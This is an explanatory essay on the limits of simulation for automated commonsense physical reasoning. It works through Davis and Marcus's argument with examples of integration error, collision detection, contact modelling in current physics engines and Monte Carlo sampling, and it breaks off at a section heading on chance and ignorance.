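# The limits of simulation in automated commonsense physical reasoning

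## What it means to answer a physical question by simulation

Commonsense physical reasoning means drawing the conclusions about everyday objects, materials and events that ordinary people reach without training in physics. A child knows that a pen rolling off a table will land on the floor, and that a jar that fits on a shelf will still fit there once it is full of pennies. Artificial intelligence researchers have tried since at least the 1970s to get machines to draw such conclusions, and they still disagree about method. A program can calculate what happens moment by moment and take the answer from the result, or it can reach the answer without calculating what happens.

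Suppose a traveller packs a shirt in a suitcase, locks it and checks it in for a flight to Chicago. The airline loses the suitcase, which turns up in Dallas three days later, battered but intact and still locked. Is the shirt inside? Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus use this example in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016) to point out that nobody could answer the question by simulating the journey. That would mean following the suitcase along every conveyor belt and through every drop and flight, and no record of these exists. But the answer follows in one step from the general rule that whatever is in a closed container stays there while the container stays closed.

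Other questions are better answered by calculation. If someone throws a ball at a wall and asks where it will come to rest, the rule that thrown things come down is true but gives almost no help. The answer depends on speed, angle and bounce, and the obvious way to get it is to work through the ball's motion.

### The loop

Simulation, in the sense at issue, means computing the successive states of a physical system from a fully specified starting state. Davis and Marcus give the procedure as a few lines of pseudocode, which come to this:

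1. Record the starting state and the starting time.
2. Choose a time step, the interval between one computed state and the next.
3. Project the current state forward by one time step, using the laws of motion and whatever the surroundings impose, such as a floor or a wall.
4. Record the new state and the new time.
5. Stop if a stopping condition holds. Otherwise go back to step 2.

A simulation outputs a trajectory, the whole sequence of recorded states. The question plays no part in computing the trajectory, so a person or another program has to find the answer in it afterwards.

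Their own illustration is a falling ball. Its state consists of two numbers, the height x and the velocity v, both measured upward. With a time step d and the acceleration of gravity g, the rule for projecting forward is

x(t + d) = x(t) + d · v(t)

v(t + d) = v(t) − d · g

and the loop stops when x is zero or less, because the ball has then reached the ground. Let the ball start at rest half a metre up, take g as 9.8 metres per second squared, and choose a time step of a tenth of a second. Four passes through the loop finish the job. The last column gives the height from the textbook formula for free fall, for comparison.

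| Time (s) | Computed height (m) | Computed velocity (m/s) | Height by formula (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | −0.98 | 0.451 |
| 0.2 | 0.402 | −1.96 | 0.304 |
| 0.3 | 0.206 | −2.94 | 0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.088 | −3.92 | on the ground |

The ball does not move in the first step because the rule uses the velocity at the start of the interval, which is zero. The computed ball lags behind the real one from then on. At 0.4 seconds it is almost nine centimetres below the floor, whereas a real ball would have landed at about 0.32 seconds. Shorter steps reduce the error but require more computation. With a step of a hundredth of a second, the loop stops at 0.33 seconds after 33 passes, and with a thousandth it stops at 0.320 seconds after 320.

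The later argument depends heavily on the words "fully specified". Davis and Marcus require completeness only relative to a chosen level of description, so the two numbers can leave out the ball's colour and material. The description must list every entity that matters at that level and specify all the properties and relations included in it, precisely enough that the next state is equally complete. This is easy for the ball, but for the suitcase the level of description would have to include what the baggage handlers did.

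The loop has variants. Some programs skip from one interesting event to the next, such as from bounce to bounce, instead of advancing in equal time steps. Some accept outside input as they run, as a video game does when the player presses a button. When the starting state is uncertain, a program can use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many possible starting states at random, runs the loop on each, and counts how often an outcome occurs. If a tower of blocks falls in 70 of 100 such runs, the program estimates the chance of a fall at 70 per cent.

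### Four things that go by the name

People use the word "simulation" for at least four different things, and an argument against one of them may leave the others untouched.

A physics engine is software that simulates objects using explicit, programmed laws of motion and contact. It runs the loop above with a much richer state and a much longer rule for projecting that state forward. Engines vary widely in what they are built to do. Game designers can use a free package such as NVIDIA's PhysX, which simulates rigid solids, cloth and liquids in real time, and the results only have to look right. At the other end of the range, scientists have simulated 200 million deformable red blood cells moving in plasma.

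A world model is a trained network that predicts how a scene will develop, either as images or as internal states. It learns regularities from data, without a programmer writing in the laws of motion. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the usual arrangement, in which one part of the network compresses what a camera sees into a compact state, a second predicts the next compact state from the history so far, and a third can turn compact states back into pictures. Running the second part repeatedly produces a rollout, which is one run of a world model or a physics engine from a given start. Oh also warns that researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently. Some reserve it for a model that can be run forward in this way, while others extend it to any network whose internal representations capture predictive regularities, even if nothing in it works as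 a separate simulator.

Psychologists attribute mental simulation to people. *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, by Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, defends a version in which the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine". This engine takes a representation of the scene and steps it forward by roughly correct physical principles, much as a game engine does, and it can reach a later state only by passing through the states in between. Unlike in a game engine, both the starting state and the steps are uncertain, so the outcome is a spread of possible futures. Whether people do this, and how often, is disputed.

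Qualitative simulation differs from the other kinds in that its states contain no measurements. Kuipers (1986), in *Qualitative simulation*, defined it as an abstraction of ordinary differential equations, and he explains its states in a later encyclopedia article, *Qualitative Simulation* (2001). Each quantity is either at a named landmark or between two landmarks, and it is rising, falling or steady. The half-metre drop becomes three states: at the starting height and steady; between the starting height and the ground and falling; at the ground and still falling. This description does not include the fall time of 0.32 seconds, and it holds for any height and any strength of gravity. When the given facts leave several continuations open, the program builds a graph of all the behaviours that the facts allow.

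Davis and Marcus criticize numerical simulation, which uses complete states and produces single trajectories, and they count Kuipers's work among the alternatives. They do not discuss learned world models separately in their 2016 paper. Some of their objections, such as the labour of writing down a correct theory of how scissors cut, apply less directly to a network that learns from video than to an engine that somebody has to program.

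### The rivals

Qualitative reasoning infers from signs, orderings and directions of change instead of numbers. For example, when a hot object touches a cold one, heat flows from the hot object to the cold one until their temperatures match, whatever their initial temperatures. Symbolic reasoning uses logic to derive conclusions from explicitly stated general rules, such as the rule about closed containers. Davis and Marcus discuss both, along with reasoning by analogy and reasoning about which physical theory suits which purpose, and regard all of these as complementary.

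Their list does not include direct answers from a trained network, which have since become the most common way for machines to answer physical questions. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images or video as input, is given the scene and the question and answers without running an engine. It often writes out intermediate reasoning first, known as chain-of-thought.

Researchers now compare these methods directly. In *Asking the World*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reconstructs a filmed scene inside a physics engine and then experiments on the reconstruction. It looks for masses, friction and similar parameters that make the simulated motion match the film, a task engineers call system identification. The agent answered 80.8 per cent of questions correctly on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, which are the sort of scene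 that suits a physics engine best. The same underlying model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 34.3 per cent when answering directly. In *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a video generator as the simulator. They found that simulation did better than chain-of-thought on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened had something been different, but worse on questions about the properties of objects.

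### The thesis of 2016

Davis and Marcus aim to sort physical questions into those where simulation works well, those where it cannot work at all, and those where it could work but something else would probably work better. They call simulation a powerful tool that is conceptually simple and fairly easy to implement, and they note that a programmer can watch the result as an animation and see what went wrong. In some circumstances they consider a physics engine the ideal solution.

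Simulation is most effective, on their account, under four conditions:

- The task is prediction. Asking where a pendulum will be in two seconds qualifies. Designing a terrarium for a toad does not.
- Complete information is available. A shopper who has yet to choose a dining table already knows that it will not go home on a bicycle, but has no particular table to simulate.
- A reasonably good theory of the process is available. Physicists have one for a swinging weight, and it would be hard to find one for a vegetable peeler.
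- The range of scales, in space and in time, is not extreme. Light from the North Star crosses more than 400 light-years and then fails to cross an eyelid one millimetre thick.

They write that simulation becomes less effective or entirely inappropriate when a condition fails, so the thesis is a matter of degree. The falling ball meets all four conditions. The suitcase badly fails the condition on information and strains the one on scale, since three days of travel would involve a great many collisions, each lasting a tiny fraction of a second.

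Defenders of simulation would contest the first condition in particular. Smith and colleagues accept that prediction is the simplest use of an intuitive physics engine, but they argue that the same engine supports other kinds of reasoning. A reasoner can infer a hidden mass by running the engine with different guesses and keeping those that reproduce what was observed. It can judge whether a ball caused an outcome by removing that ball from the scene and running the engine again. It can also plan by simulating several actions and choosing the one that ends well. If they are right, requiring "prediction" rules out much less than it seems to, and the question becomes how many runs these other uses take.

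In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, a companion paper about human thinking, Davis and Marcus (2015) distinguish a strong and a weak view of how much physical reasoning simulation could cover. The strong view is that simulation is sufficient, or very nearly so. They attribute it to Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum, who conjectured that people do most of their intuitive physical reasoning by probabilistic simulation, and to Adam Sanborn and colleagues, who explained people's judgments about colliding objects as optimal statistical inference over a Newtonian model. The weak view is that simulation is a key component that works alongside others. Mary Hegarty, for instance, held that people combine it with rules and with breaking a task into parts.

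Few researchers hold the strong view in its pure form. Smith and colleagues, including Battaglia, Hamrick, Tenenbaum and Sanborn, allow that people may use a different, more rule-based system for abstract diagrams and questions about principles.

Davis and Marcus reject the strong view and also disagree with the weak one. Like proponents of the weak view, they accept hybrids of simulation and other methods, but they differ over which part does most of the reasoning. In the companion paper, they write that simulation may play a much less central role than Hegarty supposed. For machines, they conclude that non-simulative reasoning is "not an optional extra in automated physical reasoners but … centrally important".

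### The argument in steps

Davis and Marcus argue mostly by example, and the steps of their argument are scattered across their discussion of twelve difficulties. The steps, in order, are as follows.

1. A simulation needs a starting state that is complete at some level of description, and a theory that turns each state into the next.
2. Computing power, time and memory are finite, so no usable simulation works upward from atoms. Every one relies on idealizations, deliberate simplifications of the scene such as treating the weight on a pendulum as a single point.
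3. Simulation built this way is effective when the task is prediction, information is complete, a good theory exists and the scales are moderate.
4. Many natural and simple everyday questions break at least one of those conditions.
5. Monte Carlo simulation makes up for missing information only when there is a plausible probability distribution to draw from and an easy way to draw cases that agree with what one already knows. Often one or the other is lacking.
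6. Even where all four conditions hold, another method is often easier, faster or more robust.
7. Before a simulation can run, something must choose the idealization and leave out what is irrelevant. After it has run, something must judge which parts of the output to believe. Neither job is itself simulation, and either can be harder than the run.
8. Therefore a general automated reasoner about the physical world needs other forms of reasoning, and needs them at its centre.

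The conclusion makes two claims, which rest on different support. The first is that a reasoner needs something besides simulation. This would follow just from the work of setting up and checking a simulation, even if every question were about falling balls. The second is that this something should be central. That depends on how often ordinary questions break the conditions for simulation and how often a method that takes less work is available. Davis and Marcus list many cases but do not count how often they arise. They say it is "difficult or impossible to quantify" what fraction of the physical reasoning needed for a household robot, or for understanding a story, simulation could carry out.

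## Errors in the model and in the step-by-step calculation

The falling ball meets all four of Davis and Marcus's conditions, yet its simulation ended with the ball almost nine centimetres below the floor. This was a numerical error, a difference between the exact solution of the equations and the computer's result. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, distinguish it from modelling error, the difference between the equations and the world. More computing power can shrink a numerical error, and shorter time steps did land the ball at nearly the right moment, but they don't remove a modelling error.

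### Missing theories

Good theories can be hard to find even for household tasks, and Davis and Marcus give cutting as an example. A household has perhaps a dozen kinds of cutting tool, including knives, graters, scissors, a saw and a lawn mower. Most people know what would happen if somebody tried to cut firewood with scissors, but a programmer would struggle to find good models of these tools in the physics or engineering literature. Good theories are also hard to find for turbulence and for the motion of flexible bodies through liquid, which a simulation of a swimmer would need.

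Even collisions between hard, solid objects are difficult to simulate. Many engines treat such objects as perfectly rigid and apply Coulomb's friction law, under which friction can resist sliding only up to a fixed fraction of the force pressing the surfaces together. Kurtz and Castro point out that these two assumptions can conflict, leaving some situations with no solution. Theorists avoid this problem by letting velocities change instantaneously. Other models let the objects sink into each other very slightly, as if they were springy.

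Even if everyday questions rarely need a full theory, as a defender of simulation can argue, the simpler assumptions that replace it may make simulation mostly unnecessary. For example, a program could predict whether scissors will cut a log by assuming that a blade cuts only when the hand's force exceeds some threshold for the material. This rule would probably give the right answer, and computing the motion of the scissors would add very little.

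### What to leave out of the model

Even when a theory exists, somebody has to decide how much of the scene to represent. Davis and Marcus consider a small weight on a string. A typical engine would treat the weight as a rigid shape and the string as a limit on how far apart its two ends can be. A first-year physics student would probably treat the weight as a point moving on a circle. The student's version takes less calculation and may well be more accurate, but the student has to know beforehand that the string will stay taut.

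A pendulum's string does not always stay taut. Suppose the bob hangs still on a string of length L and is knocked sideways at speed v. If v² is at most 2gL, the bob rises no higher than the point of suspension and swings back with the string taut. If v² is at least 5gL, it goes all the way round. At speeds in between, the string goes slack on the way up and the bob falls inside the circle. For a one-metre string, this happens between about 4.4 and 7 metres per second. An equation that assumes a taut string keeps the bob on the circle at every speed, and a shorter time step would not correct this error.

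A typical physics engine can model a pendulum with a slack string, because its rule only prevents the string from stretching. But the bob can also spin or rotate like a yo-yo, and the string can tangle, knot or unravel. In 2016 Davis and Marcus knew of few if any engines that handled more than taut and loose strings, and perhaps snapping ones. They did not think maximum realism would solve the problem, because a more realistic model requires more calculation and more information about the string. They also knew of no algorithm that could guarantee an efficient choice of model for arbitrary problems. Researchers have since begun to use language models to make this choice.

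Adrian Boeing and Thomas Bräunl simulated an underwater robot, 1.34 metres long, that had to follow the wall of a swimming pool at a distance of one metre. *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009) describes the simulators they used to tune its steering. Some applied drag and lift directly to the robot and left out the water. Another represented the water as particles that the robot pushed. With identical steering settings, the robot took very different paths in three simulators. Davis and Marcus reproduce such a set of paths as evidence that accepted methods can disagree radically, especially about devices with feedback. The robot steers by its measured distance from the wall, so a small difference in position changes the next steering command, and the paths separate further.

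Because simulators disagree, Boeing and Bräunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, propose tuning in several simulators at once as a general way to prepare robot controllers. Steering settings tuned in a single simulator all failed in the real pool. Settings tuned in several kept the robot at a fairly regular distance from the wall in five trials, apart from a spell of bad sonar readings in the third. The experiment was small, and faulty sonar readings also affected some of the failed runs. The method makes a controller tolerant of bad models, but it does not show which model is right.

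### Time steps that are too long

An engine that looks for collisions only at the computed instants can miss one that begins and ends in between. Davis and Marcus ask the reader to imagine holding one compact disc flat and dropping another onto it from a metre above. A body falling from rest through a height h reaches the speed

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.8 × 1) ≈ 4.43 metres per second,

which they round to about 4.5. A compact disc is 1.2 millimetres thick. If nothing stopped the falling disc, it would start to overlap the other when their facing surfaces met and would be clear of it 2.4 millimetres further down, after both thicknesses had passed. The overlap would last 0.0024 / 4.43 seconds, or 0.54 milliseconds, and any longer time step can jump over it.

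The limit on the time step is tighter if the engine must also push the discs apart in the right direction. After moving 1.2 millimetres, which takes 0.27 milliseconds, the falling disc is level with the other, and from then on its shortest way out is downwards. Davis and Marcus put the limit at a third of a millisecond, between this figure and the looser one. They write that with a longer step the collision "will be missed", but whether it is missed depends on where the computed instants fall.

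Current robot simulations often use much longer steps. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated tests of robot-control programs that used steps of 4 and 2 milliseconds, and the *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) used steps of 1 millisecond. The table applies these steps to the discs, assuming the engine has no other safeguard.

| Time step (ms) | Fall per step at impact (mm) | Chance of registering any overlap |
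|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.7 | 14% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 27% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 54% |
| 0.27 | 1.2 | 100% |

At the shortest of these steps the fall takes about 1,670 steps, nearly all of them in empty air.

Boeing and Bräunl compared seven physics engines in 2007 and found that some could miss collisions. In a test that Boeing describes, 64 small balls drop into an upside-down pyramid whose walls should hold them. At 100 steps a second, balls fell through the walls in PhysX, ODE and Tokamak, although Tokamak lost only one. Bullet failed at 15 steps a second, while True Axis passed at just five. Boeing suspected that PhysX and ODE had also mishandled the mesh describing the pyramid, so the time step may not have been the only cause of their failures.

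He attributed the differences partly to whether an engine had continuous collision detection, which works out whether the paths of two objects meet at any time during a step instead of checking for overlap only at the end. With the discs, it would find the moment the gap closes, even in the middle of a 4-millisecond step. The exact calculation is much harder for objects that rotate as they move, and Davis and Marcus note that nobody knew whether a general procedure for it could exist.

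Another remedy is to vary the length of the step. One version of Kurtz and Castro's method simulates each interval twice, once in a single step and once in two half-steps, and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance set by the user, the program discards the result and tries a shorter step. If it is well below the tolerance, the next step can be longer. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), an adaptive program separately simulated 20 balls dropped from different heights, and shortened its steps in each simulation only when the ball bounced.

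Engineers who design cars and aircraft have long used adaptive steps, but roboticists rarely have, because older methods needed extremely small steps to handle stiff contacts between hard objects. Kurtz and Castro simulated robot arms dropping a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then emptying the bin onto a wire dish rack. Their program ran more than three times faster than real time, and no object passed through another. This answers much of the compact-disc objection in principle, but users of MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and most other robotics engines still have to choose a fixed step.

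### Update rules that create energy

Even between collisions, the rule for projecting one state to the next can introduce errors that build up. Davis and Marcus give the example of a rigid pendulum, which under a simple rule swings higher each time until it goes right over the top. The algebra is short for a small swing. Let θ be the angle from the vertical, s the rate at which the angle changes, and w² the strength of gravity divided by the pendulum's length. The explicit Euler rule, which is the one used earlier for the falling ball, computes both new values from the old ones:

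θ′ = θ + d · s

s′ = s − d · w² · θ

The pendulum's energy is proportional to E = s² + w²θ². After one step it becomes

E′ = (s − d·w²·θ)² + w²(θ + d·s)² = (1 + w²d²) · (s² + w²θ²) = (1 + w²d²) · E

because the two terms containing the product θ·s cancel. The factor is greater than one at every point of the swing, so the energy can only grow. For a pendulum one metre long, w² is 9.8, and a step of a hundredth of a second gives a factor of 1.00098. Ten seconds takes 1,000 steps, and 1.00098 to the power of 1,000 is about 2.7. The width of the swing, which goes with the square root of the energy, grows by about 63 per cent. With steps ten times shorter, the energy grows by only 10 per cent in ten seconds, but it still reaches 2.7 times its starting value after 100 seconds.

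A better remedy, the symplectic Euler rule, requires no extra calculation. The program computes the new s first and then uses it, instead of the old one, to update θ. This keeps the quantity s² + w²θ² − d·w²·s·θ constant, and that quantity never differs from E by more than a fraction wd/2. For the same pendulum and step, that fraction is 1.6 per cent, so the energy fluctuates slightly around a fixed value however long the simulation runs.

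When Boeing had the seven engines in the 2007 comparison simulate a ball in free fall, most did about as well as this rule or better. An engine called Newton had more than 40 times the rule's error because it deliberately damped velocities.

Recent measurements suggest that runaway energy is no longer much of a problem. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three current engines (Isaac Sim, Genesis and a newer one also called Newton) with motion-capture recordings of real objects. In all three, a pendulum's energy was within about 4 per cent of its starting value after 100 simulated seconds. The explicit Euler rule with the same time step would have doubled the energy roughly every four seconds.

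The timing was less accurate. Isaac Sim and Newton made each swing 9 or 10 per cent too long, which is enough to put the pendulum on the wrong side after five swings, and Genesis made it almost two and a half times too long. Davis and Marcus themselves give the position of a pendulum at a given moment as an example of a question that suits simulation.

### Starts that magnify small differences

Some physical systems magnify any error, whatever method is used to simulate them. A die thrown slightly differently can land on another face, whereas a slight change in a cannon's aim only slightly changes where the ball lands. Programmers can animate a convincing die roll fairly easily, but Davis and Marcus observe that predicting a real one is extremely difficult, even from a precisely specified start.

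Simulations of stacked spheres show the opposite fault, an outcome that is too orderly. When Boeing and Bräunl dropped three spheres exactly in line, one above another, all seven engines left them stacked. The equations allow this because nothing pushes a sphere sideways when the centres are perfectly aligned. Real spheres are never perfectly aligned, and small offsets grow quickly. If a ball with a radius of five centimetres rolls without slipping from the top of a fixed ball of the same size, a small sideways offset grows roughly in proportion to e raised to the power 8.4t, where t is in seconds. An initial offset of one nanometre becomes a centimetre in about two seconds.

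Boeing blamed the result on the lack of random noise in the engines. A tiny random displacement at the start would make the spheres fall, though the simulated direction of the fall would be unreliable. The direction does not matter for the everyday question of whether the stack will stand. Similarly, many simulated throws of the die from varied starts should show each face about one time in six, which is as much as anyone can normally say before a throw. Instability therefore prevents a program from predicting a particular roll but not from estimating the odds, as long as it has a sensible range of starts to draw from.

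### Contact in current engines

Errors from time steps and update rules now have good remedies, though many engines do not use all of them. Modelling errors are harder to fix, and in current engines they are largest where objects collide or change shape. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave each engine the measured properties of the real objects and left its other settings at their defaults. For a metal block sliding down a slope, Isaac Sim and Genesis differed from the average real path by less than a single real trial typically did. For a rubber ball recorded bouncing for about 0.6 seconds, the best engine's error was 15.6 times a real trial's typical deviation from the average.

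None of the three simulators reproduced Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which one hanging ball strikes a row and the ball at the far end swings out. The simulated cradles in Isaac Sim and Newton passed on only 20 and 26 per cent as much momentum as the real one, and Genesis produced no valid run. The smallest errors for bending cloth and for stretching, shearing, twisting or bending foam were about 8 to 15 times the natural variation. An expert might have improved these figures by adjusting the settings, but an automated reasoner would have to recognise that adjustments were necessary and make them itself.

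Faster hardware does not change the contact model. MuJoCo, an engine that many robotics researchers use, models contact as soft, letting objects overlap slightly and pushing them apart over several steps. MuJoCo Warp runs many simulations at once on graphics processors, but the *Genie Sim Benchmark* notes that it treats contact the same way. Kurtz and Castro explain that in MuJoCo a sliding object hovers above the surface at a height that increases with its speed, and that shorter steps do not remove the gap. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, soft contact can represent a rubber fingertip better than a perfectly rigid model does, but it can also let a tightly fitting part slide into place where the real part would jam.

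PhysX treats contact as hard and separates overlapping objects within a single step. Zhou and colleagues found that this could turn a small geometrical error into a large error in motion. In one simulated test, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. PhysX then registered the can as inside the basket's thin wall, although the two were not touching. Within one step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out of the basket. The researchers traced such errors, typically false overlaps of about two centimetres, to a fixed cutoff that made the engine treat very small triangles as having no area.

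They then placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket. PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of cases and MuJoCo in 5 per cent, although MuJoCo's figure rose to 42 per cent when they set it to remove overlaps faster. Adopting the smaller cutoff from a later version of PhysX largely fixed the problem. One robot-control program then succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five container tasks, compared with 89 before, and its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. So the fault was local and repairable, and a check for sudden unexplained speeds was enough to flag it for human review. But anyone who used the faulty simulation to find out whether the can was still in the basket could have got a wrong answer, not just an imprecise one, even though a simple rule about objects at rest in containers gives the right answer.

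## Incomplete information and random sampling

An engine would need a complete starting state even if its contact model and arithmetic were perfect. A program that has the falling ball's height but not its velocity cannot compute the first step, and every later step depends on that one. The same problem arises when any other quantity included in the chosen level of description is missing.

Everyday knowledge rarely supplies all the details a physical simulation needs. An observer sees only the near side of an opaque object and has to guess the back. A story or a sketch may include a table without giving its height. Davis and Marcus also mention facts that people infer. Someone who watches a traveller fail to lift a suitcase learns that it is unusually heavy, but not its exact mass. This still helps to predict how the next person will fare. A dining table that a shopper has not yet chosen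 has no specific height or mass to find out.

### Counting outcomes over random scenes

The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, with its many runs from randomly drawn scenes. To estimate the probability of an outcome A given a known condition B, the program keeps only the scenes that satisfy B and counts how often A occurs among them:

P(A given B) ≈ (number of scenes with both A and B) / (number of scenes with B)

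Davis and Marcus take an example from research on how people judge block towers. Someone sees a tower imprecisely and asks how likely the red and blue blocks are to end up less than an inch apart if the tower falls. The program repeatedly shifts each block by a small random error and runs the engine, then discards the runs in which the tower stands. The answer is the share of the remaining runs in which the two blocks end up less than an inch apart.

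The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability and n is the number of scenes kept. If a tower falls in 70 of 100 runs, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 61 and 79 per cent. Halving that range takes four times as many runs. If only one scene in ten satisfies the condition B, the program must draw about 1,000 scenes to keep 100.

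This works well when a few measurements are uncertain and their errors have a known spread. Davis and Marcus agree that it is often effective but raise four objections to relying on it in general.

### Unknown shapes

A program can sample the length, width and height of a rectangular block from bell curves. It is much less clear how to sample the shape of an object known only to be solid and about the size of a fist. Davis and Marcus see no natural probability distribution over the class of all shapes.

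A defender of simulation can answer that a program needs only a distribution over the things it is likely to encounter, which it can learn from data. *Steerable Scene Generation with Post Training and Inference-Time Search* (Pfaff, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on more than 44 million computer-generated scenes, such as breakfast tables and pantry shelves. The network picks objects from a fixed library and assigns each a position and orientation. Some of its scenes contain objects that overlap or would topple, so the system then moves overlapping objects apart and runs a physics engine until everything has settled. It can also complete a partial scene, which is close to what a program needs when it can see only the front row of a shelf.

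This is a good answer for pantries, but it avoids the problem of unknown shapes because the library contains only rigid objects that somebody has already modelled. The frequencies also come from the rules that generated the training scenes, which may not match real kitchens. The original objection still applies to objects that resemble nothing in the library.

### Rare dangers

Suppose a person is standing under a scaffold and notices a tool balanced precariously on the edge. A program simulates the fall many times, and the tool never hits the person. Davis and Marcus point out that it would be a mistake to conclude that the person is safe.

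Statistics can say how large a mistake. If the true chance of a hit is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, of about

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without a hit are therefore compatible with a risk of 3 per cent, which is high enough to justify stepping aside. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for drug trials with more than 30 patients and also advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Similarly, the engine may leave something out, such as the tool bouncing off a railing, and the true risk could then exceed 3/n however many runs the program makes.

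So a careful program would not make the mistake in the example, but it might need an impractical number of runs before its results were reassuring. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to 1/p. The standard way to reduce this number is importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenes more often than they really occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. The weight is the scene's true probability divided by its probability under the biased draw.

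Suppose the tool hits the person only if it leaves the scaffold in a certain direction, which happens once in 1,000 falls. If the program draws that direction half the time, each hit gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 hits, and 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 gives the correct risk of 0.001, with a standard error of about 3 per cent of that figure. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to be as precise.

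But whoever biases the draw must know where the danger lies. Suppose the tool can also hit the person by bouncing off the wall, again once in 1,000 falls, and the biased draw happens to make this a 1-in-100,000 event. About 99 times out of 100, a batch of 1,000 runs will include no such bounce, and the program will report half the true risk with a small margin of error. About once in 100 batches, a single bounce with a weight of 100 will push the estimate to about 50 times the true risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse.

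Engineers have ways to search for the danger automatically. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) lists several, including subset simulation, which approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Here the program might first find falls that land within five metres of the person, then vary those to find falls within two metres, and so on. This works if varying near misses eventually produces hits, but a fall that hits the person after bouncing off the wall may have no near misses leading up to it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that researchers have applied importance sampling to self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance. Specialists study those systems for years, whereas the person under the scaffold has a few seconds.

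A search can also steer a learned generator towards rare scenes. Dim sum tables in the training data of Pfaff and colleagues held 17.1 objects on average, and a search guided by the number of stable objects produced one with 34, as many as the fullest training scene. Such a search can help show whether something can go wrong, but it favours crowded tables, so the share of its scenes in which a dish falls is not the probability that a dish will fall.

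### Parts that have to match

Discarding the scenes that violate a condition is practical only if enough scenes satisfy it. Davis and Marcus imagine someone who sees a nut on a bolt and wants to know how many turns will remove it. The person can't see the threads but can safely assume that the nut fits. The answer is almost certainly more than half a turn and fewer than 50. A program that randomly samples the two shapes separately will never produce a pair that fits exactly, so it would discard every scene.

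Allowing some tolerance helps less as more dimensions have to match. Suppose the program draws both diameters uniformly between 5 and 15 millimetres, and accepts a nut that is within 0.05 millimetres of the right size. About one pair in 100 passes. The spacing, depth and angle of the threads also have to match. If each further dimension also has a 1 in 100 chance of matching, the chance that k dimensions all match is 1 in 100ᵏ. The table shows how long a program that draws a million pairs per second would take to collect 100 that fit.

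| Dimensions that must match | Draws per fitting pair | Time to collect 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 second |
| 3 | 1 million | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 2.8 hours |
| 5 | 10 billion | 12 days |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 3 years |

Irrelevant facts make random sampling even less efficient. Suppose the bolt's head has seven sides and the manufacturer's monogram engraved on one of them. If the program requires samples to match the monogram too, it must keep drawing random heads until one happens to carry it, even though the engraving doesn't affect the number of turns. The program could drop this requirement before sampling if it had the knowledge that the monogram is irrelevant, but Davis and Marcus doubt that simulation could supply that knowledge.

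Probabilistic programming is one reply. A programmer describes how a scene arises, including the random choices, and states what is known, and general-purpose software then conditions on that information. Davis and Marcus thought it unclear how well such techniques would cope with geometric and physical constraints. *Scenic* (Fremont 2020) describes a language of this kind for laying out scenes, mainly road traffic for testing self-driving software. Before sampling, Scenic rules out positions that cannot work. For example, a car must lie wholly on the road, so its centre cannot be too close to the kerb. If the car must reach a junction within a time T at a speed of at most S, it must start within a distance S × T of the junction. Scenic then samples scenes and discards those that are still unsuitable.

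Every reasonable scenario that Fremont tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. But cars fit more loosely on a road than threads do on a bolt. Ruling out positions in advance reduced the number of draws by a factor of three or more, which would make little difference to the lower rows of the table. If nothing can satisfy the condition, the program never stops drawing.

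Building the condition into the generator is far better. A program can sample a bolt and then derive the nut from it, so every pair fits. Davis and Marcus accept that this would work, but they argue that if the reasoner has to write the generator, it already needs powerful spatial and physical reasoning that simulation alone could hardly provide.

Language models can now do some of this writing. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a short story about a sports contest, list the relevant factors and how they depend on each other, and write a probabilistic program to answer questions about it. The programs' answers matched people's judgments better than the model's direct answers did. But the stories involved strength and effort, not interlocking shapes. The programs also had to discard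 draws that contradicted the story, which took so long that Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples in their most complex experiment.

With a good generator, there is almost nothing left to simulate in the nut example. The number of turns is the distance the nut has to travel divided by the spacing of the threads. If the distance is between 5 and 50 millimetres and the spacing is between 1 and 2 millimetres, division gives a range of 2.5 to 50 turns, without random sampling or simulating the nut's rotation.

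### Chance and ignorance

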